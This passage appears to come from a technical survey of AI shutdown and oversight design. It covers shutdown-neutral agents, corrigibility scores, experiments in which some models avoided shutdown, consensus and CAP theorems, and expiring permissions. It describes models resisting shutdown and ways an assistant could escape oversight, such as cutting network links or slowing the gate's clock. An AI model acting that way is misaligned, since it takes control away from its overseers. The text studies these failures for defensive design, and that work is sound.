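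Neutrality alone does not settle every choice, so Thornley derives a stronger condition, under which the agent adds up its utility for each length of time it might run and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or $3 at the next step. If it takes the $1, it will have earned $1 whether it runs for one step or two, which adds up to $2. If it waits, it will have earned $0 after one step or $3 after two, which adds up to $3. The agent therefore waits, which means it can make long-term investments. But it would also wait if it had a 99% chance of being shut down before the second step, when waiting would earn only 3 cents on average. Designers can choose how much weight each length gets, but the agent cannot change the weights when the chance of shutdown changes.

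Thornley answers several objections. Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a series of trades that leaves it worse off, but the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. An agent might build other agents that resist shutdown, but copying itself would be easier, and the copies would be neutral too. An agent might also build a factory on top of the shutdown button by accident, so there should be several ways to shut it down.

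The case is harder when surviving an attempt to resist is evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose an agent expects to make 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and runs for two steps. Neutrality no longer favours either option, and the stronger condition favours resisting, by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail.

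In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to both the theorems and the proposal. The first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes may prefer to comply once asked. Thorstad accepts that agents may not always do what people want, but argues that it is a much stronger claim that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

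The evidence from actual models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied if the instruction also explained how to shut down. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions. None of these tasks involved serious harm, so we can infer little from them about what a model would do in a catastrophe.

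Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds and reported nearly perfect usefulness and neutrality. But they measured usefulness relative to the best possible result for each length of run. Suppose an agent can choose between a short run that yields at most 1 coin and a longer run that yields at most 10. If it chooses at random and then collects every coin it can, it gets a perfect score but averages only 5.5 coins.

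The same thing could happen in the office. If the assistant's server contract expires at midnight and the assistant needs a €5 renewal to finish the payroll, a neutral assistant that values only the firm's bank balance will not pay for the renewal. Someone else would have to keep the assistant running until the work is done.

### Putting obedience first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent a direct reason to defer. ("Corrigible" means willing to accept correction and shutdown.) The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, listed here from the largest weight, α₁, to the smallest, α₅:

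1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth: +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
5. Doing the task, with a score between −B and B.

The weights must be far enough apart that the lower scores cannot outweigh the higher ones. For deference, the condition is:

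2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

The left side is what the agent loses by acting without approval, and the right side is the most it could gain from the third, fourth and fifth scores together. With weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and B = 1, the loss is 20 and the largest gain is 19. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy for such an agent always waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also gives the agent the options of blocking a shutdown, causing one or deferring, and requires that blocking be a worse choice whenever the person wants a shutdown. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh a higher-ranked one. Nayebi gets the same effect from ordinary weights because the task score has a limit.

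This agent waits for approval no matter how confident it is or how often the person is wrong. An assistant sure that an action is worth +10 would still defer to the manager who errs 30% of the time, and accept an expected value of 7. Because it asks every time, it never becomes self-sufficient, unlike Plaut and colleagues' learner, and the manager's attention limits how much it can do.

Obedience does not guarantee a good result either. If the manager in the first example decided by tossing a coin, deferring to her would be worth −1, which is worse than switching the assistant off. Nayebi uses conditions from *Human Control* (2023) to guarantee that the person does not lose on average. The person must stop the agent whenever the available evidence shows that stopping is better, and shutting down at the start must not be harmful.

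A trained agent will only approximate these scores. Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure in a single round, such as acting without approval or lying, is at most Cε. ε measures the errors in the agent's scores and planning, and C shrinks as the safety margins between the weights grow. For example, if C is 1.5 and ε is 0.01, the chance of a failure is at most 1.5%.

The theorem for several rounds is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ and the discount factor γ is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. The smallest margin is at most α₄, while M is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are larger than the fourth. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but this cannot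 raise this limit, because M grows along with the weights.

So the theorem covers only agents that care very little about the future. A more patient agent may disobey, for much the same reason as in Thornley's third theorem. It earns α₁ in every round it waits for approval, so it might gain by disobeying once if that kept it running for many more rounds.

Small errors also add up quickly. The limit on the chance of failure over T rounds contains the factor

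1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

With γ = 0.1, this is 11,111 for five rounds and more than a billion for ten. Unless the agent's scores and planning are almost perfect, the limit soon exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

These guarantees apply to agents built to Nayebi's design. If an attacker may have rewritten the agent, the overseer has to check whatever program is now running. No algorithm can always tell whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Nayebi proposes checking only a fixed number of steps, and states that a randomised algorithm can then efficiently decide whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero.

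That claim is too strong. An agent could guess a random solution to a puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its chance of misbehaving would be zero exactly when the puzzle had no solution, so an algorithm that could efficiently check whether that chance is zero could also efficiently solve NP-complete problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Test runs of a fixed length can show only that violations are rare in the tested conditions, and an attacker who knows the solution could give it to the agent after the test.

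## Why consensus protocols cannot guarantee both agreement and progress

If the machine that runs the manager's gate breaks down, every payment stops. To avoid this, the firm could run three copies of the gate on different machines. But suppose the assistant is allowed to spend up to €500 a day, and it sends a €400 payment to one copy and another to a second copy at almost the same moment. If both copies approve, the firm has spent €800. The copies have to agree on which payment came first, even if one of them breaks down in the process.

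Computer scientists call this problem consensus. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, define it for a group of processes (running programs), each of which proposes a value. A process is correct if it never crashes. There are four requirements:

- Agreement: no two processes decide differently.
- Validity: if a process decides on a value, some process proposed it.
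- Integrity: each process decides at most once.
- Termination: every correct process eventually decides.

The first three are safety properties and the last is a liveness property. Chandra and Toueg first define agreement only for correct processes, but their protocols achieve the version given here. This version is a safety property because it also applies to processes that crash later.

### A slow process looks like a dead one

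The obvious protocol is for the copies to exchange votes and follow the majority. If every copy waits for all three votes, one crash makes the others wait forever. If a copy may stop waiting after two votes, the copies can disagree. Suppose A and C vote for payment 1 and B votes for payment 2, with ties going to payment 2. A and B receive only each other's votes, so each counts a tie and chooses payment 2. C receives all three votes and chooses payment 1.

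The copies could avoid this if they knew whether a missing vote was late or would never come. They cannot know this in an asynchronous system, because there is no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a process runs, and the processes have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect that another process has crashed. The problem would be solvable if messages always arrived within a known time. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalls that early protocols for that case needed f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f faulty processes. She and Michael Fischer proved that no protocol can always finish in fewer rounds.

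### The theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that consensus has no complete solution in an asynchronous system. This holds even when the only values are 0 and 1, only one process has to decide, and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though perhaps late and out of order.

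A configuration consists of the state of every process and all the messages still on their way. In each step, one process receives a message or nothing, computes, and sends messages. The processes are deterministic, so the same state and the same message always produce the same result. A protocol is partially correct if it meets two conditions:

1. No reachable configuration contains two different decisions.
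2. Each of the values 0 and 1 is the decision in some reachable configuration.

The second condition excludes a protocol that always chooses 0. A run is admissible if at most one process stops taking steps and every message to the other processes eventually arrives. The theorem is:

Every partially correct protocol for two or more processes has an admissible run in which no process ever decides.

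### The proof

A configuration is undecided if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes, and settled if only one is. An outcome can be settled before any process can detect it. The proof uses a scheduler, an opponent that chooses which process acts next and when each message arrives. It assumes that some partially correct protocol reaches a decision in every admissible run.

**There is an undecided starting configuration.** Suppose every starting configuration is settled. By the second condition, some lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing one process's input at a time leads from any starting configuration to any other, so there must be two that differ in only one input but lead to different outcomes. With three processes, for example, the inputs 1, 0, 0 might lead to 0, and the inputs 1, 1, 0 to 1. If the second process crashes before its first step, the other two must still decide. They have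 the same inputs in both configurations and receive nothing from the second process, so they reach the same decision from both. One of the two configurations is therefore not settled, which contradicts the assumption.

**The scheduler can deliver any message and still leave the system undecided.** Let C be an undecided configuration in which a message m is waiting for process p. The scheduler may let other steps happen before it delivers m. Suppose, for contradiction, that delivering m always settled the outcome, no matter when it was delivered.

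Delivering m at once settles the outcome at, say, 0. But some run from C leads to 1. If m arrives during that run, its arrival must have settled the outcome at 1. If m does not arrive during the run, the scheduler can deliver it at the end, and the outcome is still 1. So there is a sequence of steps after which delivering m settles the outcome at 1. Somewhere in that sequence is a step s such that delivering m just before s gives 0 and delivering it just after s gives 1.

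If s is a step by some process other than p, the two steps do not affect each other, so either order leads to the same configuration. But one order passes through a configuration settled at 0, and the other ends in one settled at 1, which is a contradiction.

If s is a step by p itself, suppose p stops just before taking it. The other processes must eventually decide without p, because it may have crashed. But p may only have been slow, in which case it can resume after they have decided. The outcome is then 0 if p receives m immediately, and 1 if it takes step s before receiving m. Both outcomes are therefore still possible after a decision, which is again a contradiction.

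The scheduler can keep the system undecided forever. It starts from an undecided configuration and keeps the processes in a queue. At each stage, it arranges for the process at the front to receive its oldest message, or nothing if there is none, while leaving the system undecided. It then moves that process to the back of the queue. Every process takes infinitely many steps and receives every message sent to it, but none ever decides.

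No process crashes in this run, but the possibility of a crash still prevents a decision, because the other processes must be ready to decide without p. The run is also fair, since every process keeps getting turns and every message arrives. Liveness proofs often depend on fairness, but here it is not enough to guarantee a decision.

Lynch recalls that some leading researchers could not quite believe the result and reviewed the proof several times. Designers of distributed databases had a similar problem, because the machines handling a transaction must all save its results or all discard them. Fischer and colleagues observed that the asynchronous protocols then used for this seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", in which one slow machine could make the others wait indefinitely. Their theorem implies that every asynchronous protocol for this task has such a window.

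### Two misreadings

*Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026), which argues for a particular network design, complains that people routinely cite the FLP theorem as proof that distributed consensus is impossible. Aguilera (2010), in *Stumbling over Consensus Research*, traces this misreading to the halting problem, which has taught computer scientists that impossible problems are not worth attempting. The FLP theorem is different because it concerns the worst possible schedule. To keep a typical protocol undecided, the scheduler must, for every proposal, hold back the one message that would complete a majority until a newer proposal makes that message useless. This may be very unlikely because ordinary delays are partly random, and the processes can still decide once the delays become more favourable.

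The theorem holds if one process might crash at any time, even when no attacker is choosing the network's delays and no participant lies. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies later. Each process announces itself and waits for enough announcements to make up a majority. The processes then exchange lists of whom they heard from until they can all identify the same core group and apply a fixed rule to its inputs.

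*On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony* (2026) extends this result from agreement on a single value to a broader family of tasks. Its proof does not depend on how the processes communicate, so the result is not limited to systems that pass messages.

### Networks that eventually behave

Real networks usually deliver messages promptly, with occasional periods of delay or loss. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) modelled this in two ways. In one, message delays always stay within a limit, but the designer does not know it. In the other, the designer knows the limit, but it holds only after some unknown time, and messages sent before then may arrive late or never.

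A protocol that works in the second model must preserve agreement even if the network's timing never becomes reliable. Any disagreement would occur at some finite point, and the timing could become reliable after that, so the protocol would have failed in a run it was supposed to handle. This is the bad prefix argument again, and it shows why unreliable timing can prevent termination without causing disagreement.

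For three processes, of which one may crash, their protocol works roughly like this:

1. Each process tells the current leader which values it can accept.
2. The leader picks a value that at least two processes can accept and asks everyone to lock it.
3. Each process that receives the request locks the value and confirms.
4. If at least two processes confirm, the leader decides on the value.

The processes then report their locks to one another, and each drops its lock if another process reports an equally recent or newer lock on a different value. Leadership passes to the next process, and the steps repeat. A process with a lock can accept only the locked value.

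Suppose copy A of the gate has decided on payment 1. At least two copies then hold locks on it. A later leader could propose payment 2 only if two copies could accept it, and at most one can. No copy can therefore acquire a newer lock on payment 2, so the locks on payment 1 stay in place however badly the network behaves. Once messages arrive on time, every correct copy decides within 4(N + 1) rounds, where N is the number of copies, or 16 rounds for three copies.

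The model assumes that the network behaves well forever after it settles, which no real network does. Aguilera compares this assumption to a washing machine maker's promise that the wash will finish if the machine stays plugged in. The machine only needs power until the wash finishes, but that time depends on the load, so "forever" is a convenient way to say "long enough". Aguilera also cites a proof that consensus is solvable even if messages are timely on only a single link from one process to another.

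### Tossing coins

The theorem assumes deterministic processes. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, gave a protocol that drops this assumption and works as long as a majority of the processes keep running. With three copies of the gate and two payments to choose between, each round has three steps:

1. Each copy sends its current choice to all the copies and waits until it has two choices, which may include its own.
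2. If the two match, the copy sends everyone a recommendation of that payment. Otherwise it sends a blank.
3. Each copy waits for two of these messages. If both recommend a payment, it decides on that payment. If only one does, it takes that payment as its choice for the next round. If neither does, it tosses a coin.

When one copy decides, at least two copies have recommended the payment. Every other copy that is still running therefore receives at least one recommendation, adopts the same choice, and decides on it in the next round. If all three copies toss coins instead, the results match a quarter of the time, and when they match, the next round ends in a decision.

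Ben-Or proved that the processes decide with probability 1, even if the scheduler knows everything that has happened so far. An endless run has probability zero but is still possible, because the coins might never match. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, a protocol has a property only if every run satisfies it, so this protocol lacks the termination property, although agreement holds in every run.

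The wait can be long. The chance that N coins all match is 1 in 2^(N−1), which is 1 in 4 for three processes but less than 1 in a million for 21. Ben-Or acknowledges that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially, although it stays constant if the number of crashes the protocol must tolerate grows no faster than the square root of N.

### Guessing which processes have crashed

Chandra and Toueg asked how much the processes need to know about crashes. They give each process a failure detector, which keeps a list of the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The lists may be wrong, may differ from one process to another, and may keep changing. If a majority of the processes are correct, consensus is possible with detectors that have two properties:

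- Completeness: for every process that crashes, some correct process eventually suspects it permanently.
- Accuracy: from some moment on, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects.

A detector that suspected every process would be complete but useless, like a gate that blocks everything. The accuracy requirement is still very weak, since the detectors may wrongly suspect all but one of the correct processes forever. Chandra and Toueg report that no weaker detector is enough for consensus when a majority of processes are correct.

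Most detectors rely on time limits. Each process regularly sends a message that it is alive, and the others suspect it if the next message is late. If the message then arrives, they stop suspecting it and allow more time in future. Suppose the limit starts at one second and doubles after each mistake. If the gap between messages never exceeds 40 seconds, one process can wrongly suspect another at most six times. In a fully asynchronous system, any limit may turn out to be too short, so the theorem still holds.

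If these detectors malfunction, Chandra and Toueg's protocol may never reach a decision, but its processes never disagree. This guarantee depends on the protocol as well as the detector. Another of their protocols tolerates the crash of all but one process, but only if at least one correct process is never suspected. If this assumption fails, processes can disagree. For example, if three copies of the gate suspected one another from the start, they would stop waiting for messages, and each could approve its own payment.

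Aguilera describes the same danger in systems where a backup server takes over when the main one does not answer in time. If the designer assumes that messages take at most a millisecond and one takes a second, the backup may take over while the main server is still running. A longer limit makes this less likely but leaves the system idle for longer after a real crash. Protocols such as Lamport's Paxos avoid this dilemma because only their progress depends on timing. In its prize citation for Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's paper, DISC (2007) credits the paper with helping people understand that a system can maintain safety at all times and make progress during stable periods.

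Besides the three ways round the theorem above, *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists stronger synchronisation mechanisms, which hardware might provide. Lynch and others also showed that asynchronous processes can reach approximate agreement, in which they start with numbers and only need to end up with values close together. Three overseers could use this to settle on nearly equal risk estimates, but not to agree on whether to make a payment.

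### Whether there is a most useful safe protocol

No asynchronous protocol can guarantee termination along with agreement and validity, so a designer might look for the strongest liveness property that a protocol can guarantee alongside those two. Bushkov and Guerraoui (2015), in *Safety-Liveness Exclusion in Distributed Computing*, proved that no such strongest property exists when any number of processes may crash and the processes communicate only by reading and writing shared memory. Guaranteed consensus is also impossible in that setting.

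They call one liveness property stronger than another if it permits fewer traces. The strongest of all, Lmax, requires that every correct process eventually get an answer. Their theorem covers safety properties in general, with a few mild conditions:

If there is a strongest liveness property that a system can guarantee alongside a given safety property, it is Lmax.

For consensus, Lmax is impossible, so there is no strongest achievable liveness property. Any protocol that preserves agreement and validity has some bad runs, in which a correct process waits forever. A program that never answers anybody also preserves both, and all its runs with requests from correct processes are bad. But it never produces a run in which one process gets an answer and another waits forever. If the protocol has a bad run of this kind, neither system's bad runs include all of the other's, so neither guarantee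 is stronger. If nobody gets an answer in any of the protocol's bad runs, the same comparison works with a program that answers one particular request and ignores the rest.

Any manager would choose the real protocol over the program that never answers, so the theorem partly reflects how finely the definition distinguishes between failures. Bushkov and Guerraoui get a definite result by considering only liveness properties of a certain form, which they call (l, k)-freedom. It requires that if at most k processes keep taking steps, at least l of the correct ones make progress, or all of them if there are fewer than l. The strongest such property that a consensus protocol can guarantee is (1, 1)-freedom, under which a process gets its answer if it eventually runs alone. The weakest that it cannot guarantee is (1, 2)-freedom, because with two processes running, a protocol cannot guarantee an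 answer to even one.

Even under a sensible measure of progress, there is not always a single best guarantee. Bushkov and Guerraoui report an earlier result by Taubenfeld about protocols that guarantee progress to groups of particular sizes, as long as no process outside the group interferes. A consensus protocol that uses only readable and writable memory can guarantee progress to any process working alone, or to any two working together, but not both. Neither guarantee is stronger, so a manager who asks for "the most progress compatible with the spending limit" may have to say which kind of progress matters more.

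### When the theorem applies to an overseer

Anyone who cites the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson as a limit on an AI oversight arrangement has to show that the arrangement meets all the theorem's premises. For each premise, the table gives an arrangement that does not meet it.

| Premise | Arrangement that does not meet it |
|---|---|
| Two or more participants make decisions | One manager has sole authority |
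| Their decisions must match | Any one of three overseers may stop the assistant |
| Nobody can take back a decision | An overseer may pause the assistant, and others may lift the pause |
| Both outcomes are possible | The answer to a certain kind of request is always no |
| Any one participant may crash, and the others must still decide | Everyone must vote, however long it takes |
| Delays have no limit, and nobody can reliably detect a crash | Messages always arrive within a known time |
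| The participants do not act at random | The participants toss coins to break a deadlock |

A single overseer with sole authority fails to meet the first premise. If the manager alone approves payments, nobody can disagree with her decision. Payments stop while she is ill, but that is because they depend on her, and it has nothing to do with consensus. The same is true of a single gate. By Ray's theorem, it can even be both sound and transparent if it can recognise every violation in time to block it. (The CAP theorem, about networks that split into parts, is a separate result with its own premises.)

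The three copies of the gate meet the first five premises, because they must agree on irreversible payments even if one crashes. Whether they meet the last two depends on the network and the protocol. With a protocol like Dwork and colleagues', delays would never cause the firm to exceed its spending limit, but an attacker who could keep delaying messages might hold up payments indefinitely.

A deadline for votes may not solve the problem. Suppose each member of a committee counts the votes separately and treats a missing vote after one hour as a no. A vote sent in the last second may reach one member in time and another too late, so one counts a majority for approval and the other does not. The committee can avoid this by letting one program keep the official count, but then every decision depends on that program.

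The effect of an endless delay depends on what the committee is deciding. If it cannot agree on a payment, the money stays in the account, but if it has to agree before it can stop the assistant, the assistant carries on in the meantime. Letting any member order a stop removes the need for agreement but leads to more unnecessary stops.

### Language models that fail to agree

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a group of them need not meet the last premise, but it may still fail to agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 models different starting numbers and asked them to settle on one of those numbers within 50 rounds. The models had no reason to prefer any number. In 600 runs with no hostile models, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The larger of two small models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its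 runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Mentioning that hostile participants might exist reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failed groups ran out of time instead of settling on a wrong answer.

The theorem does not explain these failures, even though the groups lost liveness more often than safety, because every message in the experiment arrived in the round in which it was sent. A few lines of ordinary code would have succeeded every time by having each participant adopt the lowest starting number. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise found that groups of models can fail to agree even when a working algorithm provably exists. These failures come from the models' behaviour, and much stronger models may do better.

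*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) raises another problem. Models that give the same answer in one round may change it in the next, so matching answers are not yet a decision. A firm that wants several models to judge a payment can avoid both problems by using the models only to cast votes and having an ordinary program run the consensus protocol. The program records each decision once and never changes it.

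## When the overseer and the AI lose contact

The theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson concerns messages that may be late but always arrive. If the link between the manager and the assistant fails, some messages never arrive. This creates a separate conflict between safety and liveness that coin tosses and clocks cannot remove.

### The CAP theorem

Suppose the firm keeps its list of approved invoices on two machines, one in the office and one in a data centre. While the link between them is down, the manager uses the office machine to withdraw her approval of an invoice. The assistant then checks the data centre machine to see whether the invoice is approved. That machine can report that it is approved, which is wrong, or wait for the link to recover, which may never happen.

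In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can always avoid this choice. Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, made the conjecture precise and proved it. Computer scientists call the result the CAP theorem, after three requirements:

- Consistency: the answers are the same as if a single machine held all the data and handled one request at a time.
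- Availability: every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets an answer.
- Partition tolerance: the other two requirements hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

No service that lets users read and change stored data on several machines can meet all three. The proof compares three runs, in all of which the network loses every message between the two machines:

1. The manager withdraws her approval on the office machine. By availability, the machine eventually confirms the change.
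2. The manager changes nothing, and the assistant asks the data centre machine about the invoice. By availability the machine must answer, and by consistency the answer must be "approved".
3. The manager withdraws her approval, the office machine confirms it, and then the assistant asks the data centre machine.

The data centre machine receives the same messages in the second and third runs. It therefore answers "approved" in the third run too, which violates consistency.

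If the network can fail, a designer can choose only between consistency and availability. Partition tolerance describes what the network might do, so a designer can't give it up in the same way as the other two properties. People often summarise the theorem as "pick two out of three", and Gilbert and Lynch do show that each pair is possible. For example, a service that ignores every request is consistent however many messages the network loses. According to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), researchers already knew of the tradeoff between consistency and availability in the 1970s and rediscovered it in the early 2000s, when many companies began to spread their websites over several locations.

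Clocks help only a little. Suppose every message either arrives within 5 seconds or never arrives, and a machine takes 1 second to reply. A machine that has waited 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 seconds without getting a reply then knows that the network has lost a message. But it doesn't know what the message said, so the three-run argument still applies.

With the clocks, a service can still make the weaker guarantee that its answers are correct whenever the network loses no messages. Without a known limit on delays, a service that always answers can't guarantee even this. A machine may give a wrong answer because it has received no messages, and the missing messages may all arrive later. It has then given a wrong answer even though no message was lost. Gilbert and Lynch also define a guarantee for networks that do lose messages. It allows out-of-date answers during an outage, but once the network has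 lost no messages for longer than some time t, later answers must reflect everything that happened before that period. The manager would then know how soon after the link recovers her withdrawal takes effect everywhere.

Ten years later, *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) described the theorem as one example of a more general conflict: an unreliable distributed system cannot guarantee both safety and liveness. Consistency is a safety property, and availability is a liveness property. The consensus theorem is another example, but neither theorem implies the other, even though consensus is harder than storing data.

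Taken literally, the general statement is too broad. As Gilbert and Lynch note, a service that only returns the first 100 decimal places of π needs no contact between its machines, so the CAP theorem does not apply to it. Some rules for the assistant need no contact either. During an outage, a gate on the assistant's own machine can enforce a fixed limit on the size of each payment without blocking any payment it would otherwise allow. The conflict arises only when the right decision depends on something that happened at the other end of the broken link.

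### What an assistant can infer from silence

The simplest case has only two parties. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to pay each new invoice unless she objects, and imposes two requirements:

- If she objects before the assistant has paid, it never pays.
- If she does not object, it eventually pays.

In one run, the manager is content and sends nothing. In another, she objects at once, but the network loses her message. The assistant receives nothing in either run, so it must do the same thing in both. If it pays after a day in the first run, it also pays after a day in the second, against her orders. If it never pays, it withholds the payment in the first run even though she had no objection.

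Choosing at random does not help. If the assistant pays with probability p when it hears nothing, it disobeys with probability p in the second run and wrongly holds back with probability 1 − p in the first. These probabilities add up to 1 however long the assistant waits and however intelligent it is.

The manager could instead require her explicit approval for every payment. The assistant would then treat silence as a no and never pay against her wishes, but a genuine invoice would go unpaid if her approval got lost. The manager faces uncertainty too. If she orders a stop and hears nothing back, she cannot tell whether the network lost her order or the assistant's confirmation.

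### Who benefits from cutting the link

A fail-closed system stops when it loses contact with the overseer, while a fail-open system carries on. The airline gates that Reddy and colleagues tested were fail-open in a similar sense, because they let an action through if their code crashed.

If outages are accidents, the manager can compare the expected harm of letting the assistant continue with that of stopping it. With one outage a month and almost no violations, letting it continue may do less harm. That estimate is useless against an adversary, who can time the outages to do the most damage. Anyone who can cut the link can free a fail-open system from oversight or halt all of a fail-closed system's work.

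The better choice therefore depends partly on who the adversary is. A fraudster who has hijacked the assistant with a hidden instruction would want it to keep running unsupervised. So would an assistant that was trying to escape oversight, and it might be able to cut the link by changing the firm's network settings. Neither gains much by disconnecting a fail-closed system. But a competitor who wants the firm to miss its payroll would prefer a fail-closed system, and could stop it by flooding the network with bogus traffic.

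An attacker also has subtler options than cutting the link. Gilbert and Lynch point out that an attack flooding a network cannot simply be modelled as a partition. An attacker might, for instance, let routine messages through and block only the stop orders. The assistant would then appear to be in contact, so a rule requiring it to stop when it loses contact would never take effect.

While out of contact, the assistant could go on reading mail and drafting replies but make no payments. Many systems similarly give different guarantees for different operations, as Gilbert and Lynch describe. For example, an online shop may let customers browse slightly outdated stock lists during an outage but insist on accurate billing records.

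Another of their examples is an airline's reservation system, which can rely on old data while most seats on a flight are free but needs increasingly accurate data as the plane fills up. The firm's daily spending limit of €500 can be handled similarly. If two copies of the gate each receive €250 of the limit in the morning, each can approve payments from its own share without contacting the other, and together they can never exceed the limit. But neither can approve a €400 payment during an outage, even if nobody has spent anything that day.

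### Permission that expires

A manager who wants to be sure that the assistant will stop, even if none of her messages get through, can give it permission that runs out. The assistant may act only while it holds a current approval. One way to arrange this is to put a gate next to the assistant and an approval program on the manager's machine:

1. The gate sends the approval program a numbered request and notes the time on its own clock.
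2. Unless the manager has ordered a stop, the program sends back a signed approval with the same number.
3. The gate allows actions until 60 seconds after the time it noted, and then blocks everything unless it has received a newer approval.

If the gate's clock may run up to 1% slow, it shows 60 seconds after at most 60/0.99 ≈ 60.6 real seconds. The assistant therefore stops within about 61 seconds of the last renewal, whatever happens to the link. Because this is a deadline, it is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it without receiving anything.

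The 60 seconds have to start when the gate sends the request. If they started when the approval arrived, an attacker could delay an approval for ten minutes and give the assistant another minute long after the manager had ordered it to stop. The number and the signature prevent an attacker from reusing an old approval or forging a new one. An attacker can also no longer keep the assistant running by blocking selected messages, because the manager stops the assistant by sending nothing.

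The arrangement also lets the manager know when the assistant can no longer act, even if her stop order is unconfirmed. If her clock may be up to 1% fast, it shows at most 60.6 × 1.01 = 61.2 seconds when the assistant's permission runs out. Once her clock shows 62 seconds since the last renewal, she knows the gate is blocking everything, even if she has heard nothing.

The impossibility argument still applies. For up to 61 seconds after losing contact, the assistant may act against an order it has not received, and after that it may stop unnecessarily. The length of the permission determines how much of each risk the manager accepts.

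Suppose accidental outages last 20 seconds on average and their lengths are exponentially distributed, which means that an outage is equally likely to end in the next second no matter how long it has lasted. The share of outages that outlast a permission of L seconds is then:

e^(−L/20)

About 5% of outages outlast a 60-second permission, and about 37% outlast a 20-second one. An outage that outlasts the permission continues for another 20 seconds on average, so the AI loses an average of 20 × e^(−L/20) seconds of working time per outage, where L is the length of the permission in seconds.

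| Length of permission | Latest time the assistant stops | Outages that interrupt work | Average working time lost per outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 61% | 12.1 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 20.2 seconds | 37% | 7.4 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 5% | 1.0 second |
| 120 seconds | 121.2 seconds | 0.2% | 0.05 seconds |

These figures assume that the permission is new when the outage begins. If the gate renews it every 10 seconds, a 60-second permission has 50 to 60 seconds left at that point, and the share of outages that interrupt work rises from 5% to 6.5%. For a 20-second permission, the share rises from 37% to 48%.

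None of this applies to deliberate outages. An attacker who can block the link indefinitely can still halt the assistant's work completely. But because of expiry, cutting the link gives the assistant at most about a minute of unsupervised action, instead of an unlimited time.

Frequent renewal is practical only if a program does it. A person would have to renew a 60-second permission at least 480 times in an eight-hour day, and would probably soon be doing it without checking. But automatic renewal shows only that the approval program is running and that nobody has ordered a stop, so the assistant keeps its permission all night while the manager is asleep.

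The guarantee depends on the gate's clock and on the mechanism that enforces expiry. An assistant that could slow the clock to a tenth of its normal speed would get ten minutes from a 60-second permission. The guarantee covers only actions that go through the gate, so it does not cover a copy of the assistant running on another machine. It also doesn't cover a script that starts in the 59th second and runs for a week, unless the gate can stop it. The manager also has to keep the signing key secret, because anyone who has it can renew the permission forever.

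### Licences for AI chips

Some researchers have proposed building expiring permission into the chips that run AI systems. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out a broader idea, "on-chip governance", in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that US export controls on AI chips work poorly on their own, and that security features on the chips could help. Their recommendations include creating a White House group to coordinate policy and using purchase commitments to reward chip makers for better security, according to a summary by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

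Under one such scheme, offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid licence, which runs out after a set time or amount of computation. The owner can load a new licence without connecting the chip to the internet. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of US policy proposals, lists offline licensing as a way to enforce export limits based on where a chip is or who is using it. A smuggled chip would keep working until its licence ran out, and then the smugglers would need a new one.

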